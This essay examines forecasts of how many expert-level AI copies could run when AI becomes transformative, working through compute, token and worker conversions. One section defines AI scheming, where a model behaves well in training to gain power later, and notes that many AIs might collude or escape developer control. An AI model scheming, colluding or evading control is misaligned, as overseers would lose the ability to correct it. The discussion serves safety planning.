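# Few or many: how many human-expert-level AIs will exist when AI becomes transformative, and what that means for AI control

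## The question and its terms

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a developer can run it many times at once. Each running instance is a copy. If one customer has a model draft a contract while another has it repair a website, two copies are running with the same weights. Forecasters who expect AI to change the world disagree about how many copies will be running when it does and how capable each will be.

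Suppose that a developer trains a system that works about as well as a professional engineer or tax lawyer, and within weeks is running a million copies of it on the training hardware. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, opens with a passage in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, describes something like this. He writes that the resources used to train a model could run "millions of instances of it", which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Now suppose that another developer builds an equally good system, but each copy needs so much hardware that the developer can run only thirty. A million copies could do much of the office work of a small country, whereas thirty would amount to one more department, and the developer would have to think hard about what to use them for.

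The number of expert-level AIs matters for safety because much of the planning for dangerous AI concerns the first systems that are both very useful and very risky. If those are expert-level systems, and there are huge numbers of them, safeguards have to work at that scale. If only dozens of expert-level systems ever exist, stronger systems may end up doing the most important work, and safeguards built for expert-level AI may not be designed for the systems that most need them.

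### What "transformative" means

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. An AI that took over most desk work in rich countries would probably qualify. The spreadsheet replaced many clerks, but its effects were too small to qualify. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* notes that the term refers to effects on the world, whereas "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" refer to what a system can do.

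The comparison with the industrial revolution is loose. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes the related criticism that even with examples, such as AI that outperforms people in a wide range of jobs, it is far from obvious what it would take for such advances to add up to a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

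Part of the dispute over few or many comes from how loosely "transformative" is defined. If it means having a large economic effect, many copies are almost implied. The United States alone has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers (Li and Bye, 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*), so thirty more experts, or even thirty thousand, would barely increase that number. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, thought that even 7 million AI workers would be too few to drive explosive growth, since the world's working population is more than a hundred times larger. But a few copies of a very able system might still have a large economic effect by inventing something, such as a cheap synthetic fuel, that changes the economy once people build it.

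Other definitions are based on one decisive ability. Karnofsky's longer definition includes AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing a new technology, without human help. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* uses the phrase "transformatively useful" for AI that could substantially reduce the risk from later AIs, probably by speeding up research and development by a large factor, perhaps thirtyfold. A single copy might be enough to show that a system can do a scientist's job, whether its developer then runs thirty copies or a million. Many weaker systems may already have remade the economy by then, or a few capable systems may arrive first.

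Some definitions mix the two. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, has used "transformative AI" to mean AI that "if deployed widely" would bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution (quoted in *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk*). A system with thirty running copies can meet that definition, because it requires only that wide deployment would have that effect. A forecast that transformative AI in this sense will exist by some date therefore gives no information about how many copies will be running then.

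### Copies and workers

A human-expert-level system is an AI that does most of a skilled professional's remote work about as well as the professional does. A system at the level of a tax lawyer would read a client's file, find the relevant rulings, draft the advice, revise it after a phone call and pick up the case again three weeks later. It would not need to appear in court. A model that passes the bar exam but can no longer keep track of a case after a day does not meet this definition.

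An expert-equivalent worker is the amount of running AI that produces what one human professional produces in the same time. One copy of such a system may be worth several of these workers or only a fraction of one, partly because of working hours. The "agents" that Li and Bye count are copies, in the sense of continuously running sessions. Because a copy can run through nights and weekends, they count each one as about 4.2 full-time employees, dividing the 168 hours in a week by 40.

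Speed makes a larger difference. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, copies think at 50 times human speed. Thirty copies working nonstop at human speed would supply as many hours as 126 employees. At 50 times human speed, they would supply as many as 6,300. By Epoch AI's rough count in October 2025, about 10,000 people worked at all the leading AI developers combined. Thirty copies could therefore supply the working hours of a research group or of something closer to an industry. Neither hours nor speed measures the quality of the work, which Li and Bye acknowledge varies.

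A more demanding conversion starts from finished tasks. Denain and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, on software tasks that take a human coder about an hour, such as debugging a program. An eight-hour day of such work therefore takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and hardware that produces that many tokens in a day counts as one worker, however many copies of the model it runs. The conversion works only for tasks the AI can do, so a model that cannot run a clinical trial counts as zero clinical researchers, however many tokens it produces.

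Estimates also differ in whether they measure capacity, the number of copies the hardware could run, or deployment, the number actually running. A data centre with room for a million copies but customers for only 200,000 has a deployment of 200,000. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a running list of the organisation's findings, gives a capacity estimate of 33 to 171 million simultaneous copies of leading models on the memory chips shipped through 2027. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will keep pace or the build-out will end in a glut of agents.

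Capacity depends on both the number of chips and how much work each can support. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in raw computing power, so each unit of computing power could support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

### Why there might be few

Three things could keep expert-level systems few: the cost of running them, restrictions on access, and early replacement by stronger models.

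The cost of running a system limits how many copies can run. A system might reach expert level only through inference scaling, which means using much more computation on each task. The computation used to run a trained model, called inference compute, may be scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that demand is growing roughly tenfold a year, plausibly faster than supply, which would raise the price of the most capable models. The estimates behind this are very uncertain. However, Emberson and Roodman, in a report on Epoch AI's list, find that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, a budget that pays for thirty copies today would pay for 390 in a year, about 5,000 in two years and more than 850,000 in four. High cost could well keep expert-level systems few at first, but probably not for long. The main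 doubt is whether a rate measured on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill also applies to months of professional work.

Restricted access is a limit on deployment. A developer or a government might confine a system to a few vetted teams because it is too good at breaking into computers. But a system with few permitted users can still run as many copies. AI 2027 forecasts that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI for its own research, using 6% of its computing power. Outsiders might have no access to any of them. Restricting access keeps the number of copies small only if whoever holds the system also limits their own use of it.

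Early replacement limits how long expert-level AIs are in use. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes, without endorsing it, a sequence that many people in the San Francisco AI world take for granted: developers build an AI as good as their top researchers, run millions of instances of it, and use the resulting discoveries to train successors much smarter than any human. Expert-level copies are then numerous, but perhaps only briefly. In a variant, the first few dozen copies contribute enough to the next model that developers give the hardware to the successor before the expert-level system spreads. The expert-level system would then have been rare because it was replaced early, even though it was never expensive or secret.

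The critical window is the period from the first AIs that are very useful or very dangerous until much stronger ones replace them. If such a system appears in March and a far stronger one replaces it in December, the window is nine months. Redwood Research says that a developer building as fast as possible might go from the first transformatively useful AI to AI that nobody can control in less than a year.

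It matters which of these causes makes expert-level systems scarce. Falling prices would end a scarcity caused by cost, and a change of policy would end one caused by restriction. But if stronger systems replace expert-level ones early, the expert-level systems may never later be both numerous and the strongest available.

### Number and ability

AI systems can be few or many, and weak or powerful, which gives four cases. People tend to conflate number with ability, so "a few powerful systems" and "many weak ones" sound like the only alternatives.

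| | About as able as a human expert | Well beyond any human expert |
|---|---|---|
| **Many copies** | A million copies doing the work of engineers, lawyers and analysts | A million copies, each able to solve problems that defeat the best research teams |
| **Few copies** | Thirty copies that add one department to one company | Thirty copies that produce a handful of discoveries nobody else could make |

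AI 2027's forecast fits the case of many copies well beyond expert level. Amodei's "country of geniuses" is harder to classify, because a genius is more capable than an ordinary expert and he also describes the copies as working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

How far numbers can make up for ability is disputed. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner but helps much less with the hardest ones, where the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He admits that he would like more experimental data. Trammell, in a July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, raises a similar worry about automated research, where progress may depend on how well the work of millions of virtual researchers can be divided and recombined. If they are right, a million expert-level copies would be an enormous workforce but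 would not add up to a superhuman scientist. The sequence that Inference Magazine describes requires only that such a workforce can find the improvements that go into training a better model. On that view, the four cases may be stages that a single developer passes through.

### What AI control assumes

An AI is scheming if it behaves well under training and testing in order to gain power later. A scheming bookkeeper, for instance, would keep honest accounts for a year to get signing rights. AI control means safety measures meant to prevent unacceptable outcomes even if the AI is trying to subvert those measures. Redwood Research compares it to security at serious companies, which cannot be sure that no employee has been bribed and so aim to stay safe even if some have. Alignment, by contrast, is the attempt to make sure that the model is not scheming.

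Control depends on AIs that are capable enough to be useful but not capable enough to defeat the control measures. Redwood Research expects developers to pass through such a range. The number of copies affects where the range begins, because the organisation defines a transformatively useful AI by what it could do "if fully deployed". A million expert-level copies might speed up safety research enough to qualify, but thirty probably would not unless they were very fast. To get the same help from thirty copies, a developer would need each one to be more capable, and so closer to the level at which control fails. If stronger models arrive early, the developer will have little time in this range. However, Redwood Research also counts the combined power of many AIs, and the chance that they collude, among the main reasons to expect control to be hard. *The Case Against AI Control Research* argues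 that most of the risk comes from later and stronger systems, not from those in this range.

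## How many copies the training hardware can run

When a training run ends, the chips used for it can run the finished model. Most estimates of how many copies could initially exist start from how much work those chips can do. Lukas Finnveden's *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023) gives a short formula for this.

### From training to running

A model's size is p, its number of weights, or parameters. To process one token, the hardware performs k arithmetic operations per parameter, or kp in total. In theory k is about 2, but Finnveden uses 4 because he assumes that chips achieve only half their theoretical speed.

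Training takes about 3kp of computation per token, three times as much as running the model. The hardware first runs the model on a stretch of text, which takes kp per token. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 2kp more.

The amount of text is the other thing to settle. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers get the most from a training budget if they increase the text in proportion to the parameters. Write m for the number of tokens per parameter, about 20 for Chinchilla. The model then trains on mp tokens, and the whole run costs

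3kp × mp = 3kmp² operations.

Suppose the run takes N seconds. The hardware has to perform 3kmp²/N operations per second. Producing a token afterwards costs kp operations, so the same hardware can produce

(3kmp²/N) ÷ kp = 3mp/N tokens per second.

The k cancels, and mp is the length of the training text, so the hardware can generate tokens with the finished model three times as fast as it processed them in training. If it trains on 12 trillion tokens in 100 days, it can produce 36 trillion in the next 100.

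Under this rule, the hardware used to train a larger model can run more copies of it, because training compute rises with the square of p, while the compute needed to run each copy rises only in proportion to p. Doubling the parameters also means doubling the training text, so training takes four times as much compute and needs four times as many chips to finish in the same time. Each copy takes twice as much compute to run, so those chips can run twice as many copies. By Finnveden's arithmetic, a year-long training run for a model with 100 trillion parameters would leave hardware capable of 200 million tokens per second, and a model ten times larger would leave enough for 2 billion.

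He also considers the possibility that an AI learns long tasks only from long examples. If each example takes as much compute as H tokens, the training compute and the later capacity both grow by a factor of H, and the formula becomes 3mpH/N. With hour-long examples and a three-month run, the training hardware for the 100-trillion-parameter model could process something like a trillion tokens per second.

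### Half a million streams

For a worked example, Finnveden took the world's stock of AI chips in 2023, which could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, and supposed that a quarter of it, 10²¹, spent a year training one model. A year is about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the run has 3 × 10²⁸ operations to spend. Setting 3kmp² equal to that, with k at 4 and m at 20, gives p² = 1.25 × 10²⁶, or a model of about 11 trillion parameters. Each token then costs about 44 trillion operations, and 10²¹ divided by 44 trillion is about 23 million tokens per second. (Finnveden's last line prints 1.6 × 10¹³ parameters where it needs 1.1 × 10¹³. The printed figure would give only 16 million tokens per second.)

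If each copy produces 50 tokens per second, 23 million tokens per second is enough for about 460,000 copies, which he rounds to 500,000. The 50 was a guess about future models. The fastest published speed he knew of for a very large model was 34 tokens per second, and GPT-4 typically managed 20 or fewer. Speeds have since risen. According to a later review posted beneath Finnveden's essay, 100 tokens per second is common for leading models, and about 1,000 is possible on specialised chips. At 100 tokens per second, the same hardware runs 230,000 copies, each doing twice as much, so total output stays the same.

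Cancelling k assumes that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it. They are often less efficient at running it, because a chip that generates text one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. *Counting AGIs* cites an estimate that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, reaches about 15% of its theoretical limit when it runs a model like GPT-4. If chips train at 50% of their limit but run at 15%, Finnveden's 23 million tokens per second falls to about 7 million. Techniques such as using less precise arithmetic, or training a smaller model to imitate the large one, raise the number.

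### Five forecasts and what separates them

Several well-known forecasts assume that the hardware used to train an AI can then run many copies of it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. His estimate takes the total computation used in training and spreads the same amount over a year of running copies. If training took 100 days, the same chips could run those copies for a year with most of their capacity left over.

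His estimate assumes a huge training run. By Finnveden's formula, running 300 million copies for a year, each at 10 tokens per second, would require a model with about 1.5 quadrillion parameters. That is roughly 3,000 times the size that Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, inferred for GPT-4. A smaller model would be enough if it needed far more training per parameter than Chinchilla did.

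Davidson's own estimate started from GPT-4. He estimated that its training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The Chinchilla rule implies a model of about 500 billion parameters, which uses 10¹² operations per token, so the hardware could produce 3 million tokens per second. Davidson assumed that each human-equivalent needs 10 tokens per second, which gives 300,000 copies. *Counting AGIs* presents this calculation with a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, Epoch AI's more recent figure, but keeps Davidson's result. The smaller run would give 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and about 200,000 copies if the number of operations per token stayed the same.

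He then supposed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Training would take a hundred times as much computation and running each copy ten times as much, so the number of copies would grow tenfold with each generation, to 3 million and then 30 million. His figures are much larger if the first human-level system needs a much larger training run. In a later report he considered a system that takes 10³⁶ operations to train and 10¹⁶ per second to run, in a year when the world has 10³⁷ operations available. A tenth of that year's computing would run about 3 trillion copies.

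Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He assumed that the cost per token stays roughly flat as models improve. As evidence, he noted that GPT-4's price per token when he was writing was lower than GPT-3's at its release. His explanation was that better algorithms roughly cancel the growth in running costs that the Chinchilla rule predicts. Prices are only indirect evidence of costs, and he said only that the assumption "doesn't seem crazy".

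The larger the training run, the more it matters whether bigger models need more computation to run. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 over the same number of days. If the computation needed to run each copy rises with the square root of training computation, as Davidson assumed, the hardware can run 100 times as many copies, or 30 million on his figures. If the computation per copy stays the same, it can run 10,000 times as many, or 3 billion.

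Amodei's estimate is only "millions of instances", but at the speeds he expects, these amount to tens or hundreds of millions of human-equivalents. He gives less of a derivation than Davidson or Aschenbrenner. For speed, he reasons that larger models are slower and newer chips are faster, and that the two effects have roughly cancelled out so far.

Unlike the other estimates, the AI 2027 forecast of a million copies counts only those running on the 6% of one company's chips that it uses to run AIs for its own research. The company has 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the processing power of one H100) by the end of 2027, so a 6% share gives each copy about one. Each copy thinks at 500 words per second. If the company used all its chips to run the model, it would have about 17 million copies. The forecast relies on large efficiency gains and specialised chips, and Romeo Dean,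 who made the forecast, notes that the later parts of his calculation depend heavily on the rapid progress the scenario assumes. The forecast is also for superintelligent systems, so it doesn't directly count expert-level ones.

| Forecast | Computing power counted | Assumption that drives the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | One training run's worth, spent again over a year | A very large training run | Several hundred million copies |
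| Davidson | The chips that trained GPT-4 | Cost per token rises more slowly than training cost | 300,000 copies, then ten times more per generation |
| Aschenbrenner | A leading developer's chips for running models | Cost per token stays flat | Perhaps 100 million human-equivalents |
| Amodei | A training cluster of about 2027 | Copies work at 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions of copies |
| AI 2027 | 6% of one company's chips in late 2027 | Large efficiency gains and specialised chips | A million copies at 50 times human speed |

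### The five methods of *Counting AGIs*

*Counting AGIs* (2024) compares estimates under several of these assumptions. It divides the available computing power by the amount that one human-equivalent AI needs. It estimates the available computing power from Epoch AI's projections of the largest feasible training runs, assuming that each run lasts 100 days. The projected run for 2030, 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations, implies chips that together perform 2.2 × 10²² operations per second.

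Most of the methods also need a human work rate in tokens per second. The essay uses four, from 1.16 (typing speed) to 13.33 (Davidson's generous estimate, which counts everything a person writes, says and thinks). The choice of rate alone can change the estimated number of copies by a factor of more than 11, and none of the four rates measures finished work.

The first method assumes a fixed ratio between the compute used to train a model and the compute used to run it for one token. With GPT-3's ratio, the training hardware could run between about 7,800 and 90,000 human-equivalents. With GPT-4's, it could run between 52,000 and 595,000, or ten times more if GPT-4 uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token. These estimates don't depend on the size of the training run. In Finnveden's terms the ratio is 3mp, which grows with the model, so holding it fixed assumes that developers build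 ever larger models without training them on any more text. The essay describes this as its least appealing method, and there seems to be little reason to rely on it.

The second method adopts Aschenbrenner's assumption of flat costs. It starts from an estimate of ChatGPT's traffic, about 9 million tokens per second, or some 675,000 human-equivalents at Davidson's rate. It then scales this up in line with the projected training runs, to 125 million for 2027 and 6.1 billion for 2030. The starting figure measures deployment but the scaling follows capacity, so if OpenAI had idle chips at the time, the method undercounts from the beginning.

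The third estimate doesn't use tokens. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match the human brain, given the right software. If one human-equivalent needs that much, the 2027 hardware could run about 450,000 and the 2030 hardware 22 million. These numbers depend mostly on the software condition, because Carlsmith estimated what would be enough in principle, and the first expert-level systems may be much less efficient than a brain, or more efficient.

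The fourth method counts chips and accounts for the memory problem that Finnveden's formula omits. An H100 running GPT-4 produces about 256 tokens per second. *Counting AGIs* assumes that a 2030 model has 100 times as many parameters and runs 100 times more slowly, at 2.56 tokens per second per chip. A leading company with about 100 million H100-equivalents could then produce 261 million tokens per second, or between 20 million and 225 million human-equivalents. Better use of memory might triple that. AI 2027 has each H100-equivalent producing well over 500 tokens per second in 2027, at least 200 times the rate in *Counting AGIs*. Its estimate is higher because it assumes efficiency gains that *Counting AGIs* leaves out.

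All four methods treat a token from the AI as being worth as much as a token from a professional. The fifth adjusts for this with a number for ability per token. If a model needs 1,000 tokens to do what a person does with one, its ability per token is 0.001, and the same hardware supports a thousandth as many human-equivalents. The essay prints the adjustment in the wrong place:

computing power ÷ (cost of one human-equivalent × ability per token).

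Dividing by 0.001 would multiply the number of workers by 1,000. The adjustment should multiply the result:

(computing power ÷ cost of one human-equivalent) × ability per token.

The essay's results follow the corrected version. For 2030, they range from one human-equivalent, using the first method and an ability per token of 0.00001, to 611 million, assuming flat costs and an ability per token of 0.1. Nobody had measured ability per token for systems that did not yet exist, and the essay presents its values for it only as a reasonable range.

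The essay concludes that the first human-level systems would probably be equivalent to between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of human professionals, more likely towards the top of that range. This range is partly a judgement, since the second method gives billions from 2029 onwards and the fifth can give almost nothing. The essay also reports an average of 61 million after dropping the ten highest and ten lowest estimates. I would put no weight on that average as a forecast, because it combines estimates from contradictory methods and for years a decade apart.

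### Which hardware to count

These estimates mostly count the chips that trained the model, or those of the company that trained it, but the world has many more. Suppose a developer trains a model on a hundredth of the hardware in Finnveden's example. The model has about 1.1 trillion parameters, and the developer's chips can produce about 2.2 million tokens per second. All the hardware in the example, which performs 10²¹ operations per second, could produce about 220 million. A model trained with less compute can run fewer copies on its training hardware but more across the world, which is why Finnveden treats 23 million tokens per second as a rough lower bound on what the world could run.

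He expects a large share of the world's chips to end up running human-level AI because that would be their most valuable use. The developer might buy more chips or sell its software to people who have them, or a government might seize the software. He concedes that a quarter of the world's stock is probably too high, since many chips lack the memory for such large models. But running a model requires less specialised hardware than training it, so some chips that couldn't train the model could still run it.

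Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection to *Counting AGIs*. He argued that the count should be based on most of the world's computing power, and that a count of one company's copies holds only until someone else reinvents the system or the company finds the money and signs the contracts to rent more chips.

Will Taylor, responding on the essay's behalf, said the interval might be substantial. The essay describes several ways progress could stall once AI reaches human level, including a government pause or a war over Taiwan that cuts off the chip supply. Taylor added that a barely general AI is less likely to escape its developer's control than a superintelligent one, and that the essay allows for rival projects by multiplying its totals by two or three.

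The reply shows that human-level systems might remain the strongest for some time. It gives less reason to think that one company's fleet would stay small, since a long stall also gives the company more time to rent chips. A better argument in the essay is that rival companies will want their chips for themselves, and that a government that built such a system might refuse to run it on hardware it doesn't control. Those obstacles could last for years, but a shortage of money probably would not, because an expert-level system could earn so much.

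How much the dispute matters depends on how concentrated the hardware is. In AI 2027's forecast, the leading company uses 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027, so counting the whole world's hardware instead of just the company's multiplies the number of copies by five to seven. Training runs take up no more than about a fifth of the company's computing power, so the company has at least about five times the hardware that its training runs use, and the world has at least about 25 times. A factor of 25 is large, but it is much smaller than the factor of 100,000 by which *Counting AGIs* allows ability per token to vary.

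The training hardware may also be only the first part of a fleet still under construction. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, suggests that when a new generation of chips arrives, a company at first has too few to serve a larger flagship model to all its users. It therefore makes sense to train the next model on those chips and serve it once the company has built more of them. If so, the training hardware gives a fair estimate of the number of copies in the first weeks, but the number a year later would be much higher. The early number may matter more for safety planning, because the developer needs working safeguards by then.

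### Whether the 2023 rule still holds

Part of Finnveden's formula is arithmetic that holds however the developer trained the model. Dividing a cluster's computing power by the compute needed per token gives the number of tokens the cluster can produce. The other part, about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, is an empirical rule for training a text-predicting model with the least compute.

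Developers had reason to depart from that rule even before they changed how they trained models. For a given level of ability, a smaller model trained on more text takes more compute to train but less to run. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* predicts that a developer will have a million human-level AIs as soon as training ends. It notes that Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 200 tokens per parameter for the 70-billion-parameter version. With a fixed training budget, the number of tokens the hardware can later produce grows with the square root of the number of training tokens per parameter. A tenfold increase in text per parameter therefore roughly triples the output, so the 2023 rule gives too few copies for models trained this way.

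Reinforcement learning is a larger departure. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program, and a score for each attempt determines how its parameters change. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it reported that results improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question, neither of which requires a larger model. The square in 3kmp² came from parameters and text growing together, whereas reinforcement learning can increase training compute without increasing p.

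The effect of reinforcement learning on the number of copies depends on whether the developer adds chips or trains for longer. Suppose a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as it did on the original training. If it doubles its chips to finish in the same time, it can run twice as many copies afterwards, because each copy needs the same computing power as before. If it uses the same chips for twice as long, it can run no more copies than it could have without the extra training. Most of the forecasts start from the size of the training bill, which is the same in both cases.

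Extra chips can only partly replace time. Each round of reinforcement learning has to wait for the model to finish its attempts, and Nesov points out that slow generation on older hardware reduces the number of training steps that fit into a few months. A company in that position might prefer faster chips to more chips, and its training bill would then be a poor guide to how many copies of the model it could run.

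Finnveden's H seems the natural way to extend the formula to reinforcement learning, since each attempt at an hour-long task is a long example that takes a lot of compute. But the figure of 20 examples per parameter comes from models trained to predict text. If a model can learn a long task from far fewer attempts, multiplying by H while leaving m at 20 would overestimate both the training compute and the number of copies the hardware can run.

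The line between training and running has also become less clear. AI 2027 forecast that leading companies would shift computing power from initial training on text to later training and to producing synthetic data, which is text that models write for other models to learn from. By late 2027, the leading company would use 20% of its computing power for synthetic data and 35% for research experiments. Models have to run to write synthetic data or to attempt practice tasks in later training, so such a company would be running many copies well before it finished training its next system. Using those copies for other work would mean giving up some of that training.

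Reinforcement learning can also increase the number of tokens each job takes, because reasoning models often write at length before they answer, so the hardware may produce more tokens per second and still do the work of fewer people. Even without that change, tokens per second give only a rough estimate of the number of workers. At 23 million tokens per second, Finnveden's hypothetical cluster would produce about 2 trillion tokens a day. If its model needed as many tokens for a day's work as Denain and colleagues found for GPT-5 on software tasks, the cluster could do the work of between 250,000 and 2.5 million human experts, but only on tasks within the model's abilities.

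## How many expert-equivalent workers existing systems amount to

Denain, Ho and Sevilla at Epoch AI estimate that in October 2025 OpenAI had enough hardware to do the work of about 7 million people, counting only tasks that its models could already do. This central estimate is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. It is based on GPT-5, which people were already using, whereas the forecasts from training compute concern models that did not yet exist. The 90% interval runs from 400,000 workers to around 300 million, and much of that uncertainty comes from deciding how many GPT-5 tokens equal a day of human work.

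### From tokens to workers

Denain and colleagues estimated GPT-5's daily output in two ways, one of which starts from hardware. They estimated that OpenAI had the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s and used 44% of it, or about 480,000 H100-equivalents, to run models. They assumed that chips running a model reach only 5 to 30% of their theoretical speed, which leaves about 10²⁵ operations a day. Generating a GPT-5 token probably takes 100 to 600 billion operations, so this hardware could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

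The other estimate starts from usage. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and at the rate it was growing it would have reached 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Businesses that connect their own software to the model might add another 25%, for a total of 20 trillion.

Epoch AI mixes a hardware-based estimate of capacity with a usage-based estimate of deployment and gets a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day, so the 7 million figure is not purely an estimate of either. If the hardware could produce 100 trillion tokens a day, OpenAI's capacity was about five times what the median implies.

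The first conversion from tokens to workers uses human thinking speed, estimated at about 380 words a minute. Over an eight-hour day that comes to about 240,000 tokens, and dividing 19 trillion tokens by that number gives about 80 million workers. The calculation assumes that a token from GPT-5 achieves as much as a token of human thought.

Their alternative estimate is based on how many tokens GPT-5 actually used on software tasks set by METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own. If a day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, 19 trillion tokens a day amounts to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

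On these tasks, GPT-5 used 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person would think in the same working time. A likely reason is that it writes out its failed approaches, as well as steps that an experienced programmer takes without putting them into words. In translation, by contrast, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than the thinking-speed figure would allow a human translator. Denain and colleagues combined the two conversions to avoid relying too heavily on either. But for software work there is little reason to keep the thinking-speed figure, since METR's tasks give a direct measurement.

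Even that measurement comes from hour-long tasks, so it describes a programmer who closes eight bug reports in a day. A programmer who spends the whole day on one obscure fault may be harder to match. Token use also varies between attempts at the same task. Lee, in *AI's memory boom faces a costly reality check*, cites research in which the same model used up to 30 times as many tokens on one attempt at a problem as on another, and could not predict its token use beforehand.

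A rough check using a different method gives a figure near the bottom of the METR-based range. The blogger caseymilkweed estimated in *Compute as People*, from task data and prices, that one H100 does about as much in half an hour as an expert does in an hour, again only on tasks that models can already solve. At that rate, 480,000 H100-equivalents running all day would do the work of about 2.9 million people. This method avoids guessing how large GPT-5 is, but it isn't an independent check because it also draws on measurements of AI agents doing technical tasks.

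Comparing OpenAI's hardware with the human brain gives a much smaller number. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, which Carlsmith thought was more likely than not to be enough, then 10²⁵ operations a day could run only about 100,000 brains, or roughly one-seventieth of 7 million. Epoch AI puts the difference at about 500-fold, but its own figures don't support that. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million, and the article's subtitle, as it appears in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, still describes OpenAI as able to deploy "tens of millions of digital workers". The 500-fold figure may be left over from an earlier draft.

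Part of the 70-fold difference comes from working hours. The 100,000 brains run around the clock, while each of the 7 million workers works eight hours a day. Converted to eight-hour days, the brain-based count is about 350,000, which reduces the difference to about 20-fold.

| What counts as one worker's day | Amount needed | Workers on OpenAI's hardware, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours at human thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | About 80 million |
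| Eight hours of METR's software tasks, done by GPT-5 | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Eight hours of a brain's estimated computation | 3 × 10¹⁹ operations | About 350,000 |

The rest of the difference comes from how much of the job the worker can do. GPT-5 uses at most about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations on a day of METR's tasks, which is a sixth of the brain-based allowance, and it may use several hundred times less than the allowance. The measured figure is clearly better for counting what GPT-5 could do, but GPT-5 could do only some of a programmer's job. A system that could do all of it might need far more computation for each hour of work, and the brain-based count could then be the better guide to the first real experts.

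OpenAI's hardware has grown since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts it at 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 386,000 a year earlier. If the company still used 44% of its hardware to run models, and nothing else in the calculation changed, the estimate of 7 million would rise to about 11 million.

### Capacity on the chips shipped through 2027

The current estimate of capacity covers the whole world's hardware and counts copies instead of workers. In an Epoch AI report published on 2 October 2026, Jason Li estimates that 33 to 171 million copies could run simultaneously, assuming they all use frontier models. With efficient open models, the memory shipped through 2027 could run billions of copies. Li bases his estimates on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory mounted beside an AI chip's processor), benchmarks of how many users or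 agents a given system can serve, and the cost of an hour of an agent's work.

The 2025 estimate was based on arithmetic operations, but for agents memory is often the tighter limit. A chip has to hold the model's weights, which all the copies on it can share, and a separate record for each copy (the KV cache) of everything that copy has read and written so far. If a group of chips has 10 terabytes of memory, the weights take up 1 terabyte and each agent's record takes up 10 gigabytes, the group can hold 900 agents. With a model that stored the same record in 1 gigabyte, it could hold 9,000, even if the chips did no more arithmetic per second. Such differences probably explain much of why the estimate for efficient open models is so much higher.

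The supply of memory is uncertain because manufacturers don't always report which chips they sold. Nvidia's H200, for instance, has 76% more memory than the H100 in the same product family. To estimate the memory bandwidth shipped so far, Epoch AI had to model how quickly buyers moved from the H100 to the H200 and weight the results by how well they matched six known data points.

A larger difficulty is that "one agent" isn't a fixed amount of work for a chip. Artificial Analysis's AA-AgentPerf benchmark replays recorded sessions of coding agents to find how many a system can serve at once while still answering quickly enough. According to NVIDIA, each request involves 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, averaging about 27,000. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, which compares hardware on a much heavier load. Each agent in that index already has 262,000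 tokens in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones per request, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. That is about ten times as many tokens per agent as in AA-AgentPerf, so a chip will usually hold far fewer of these agents.

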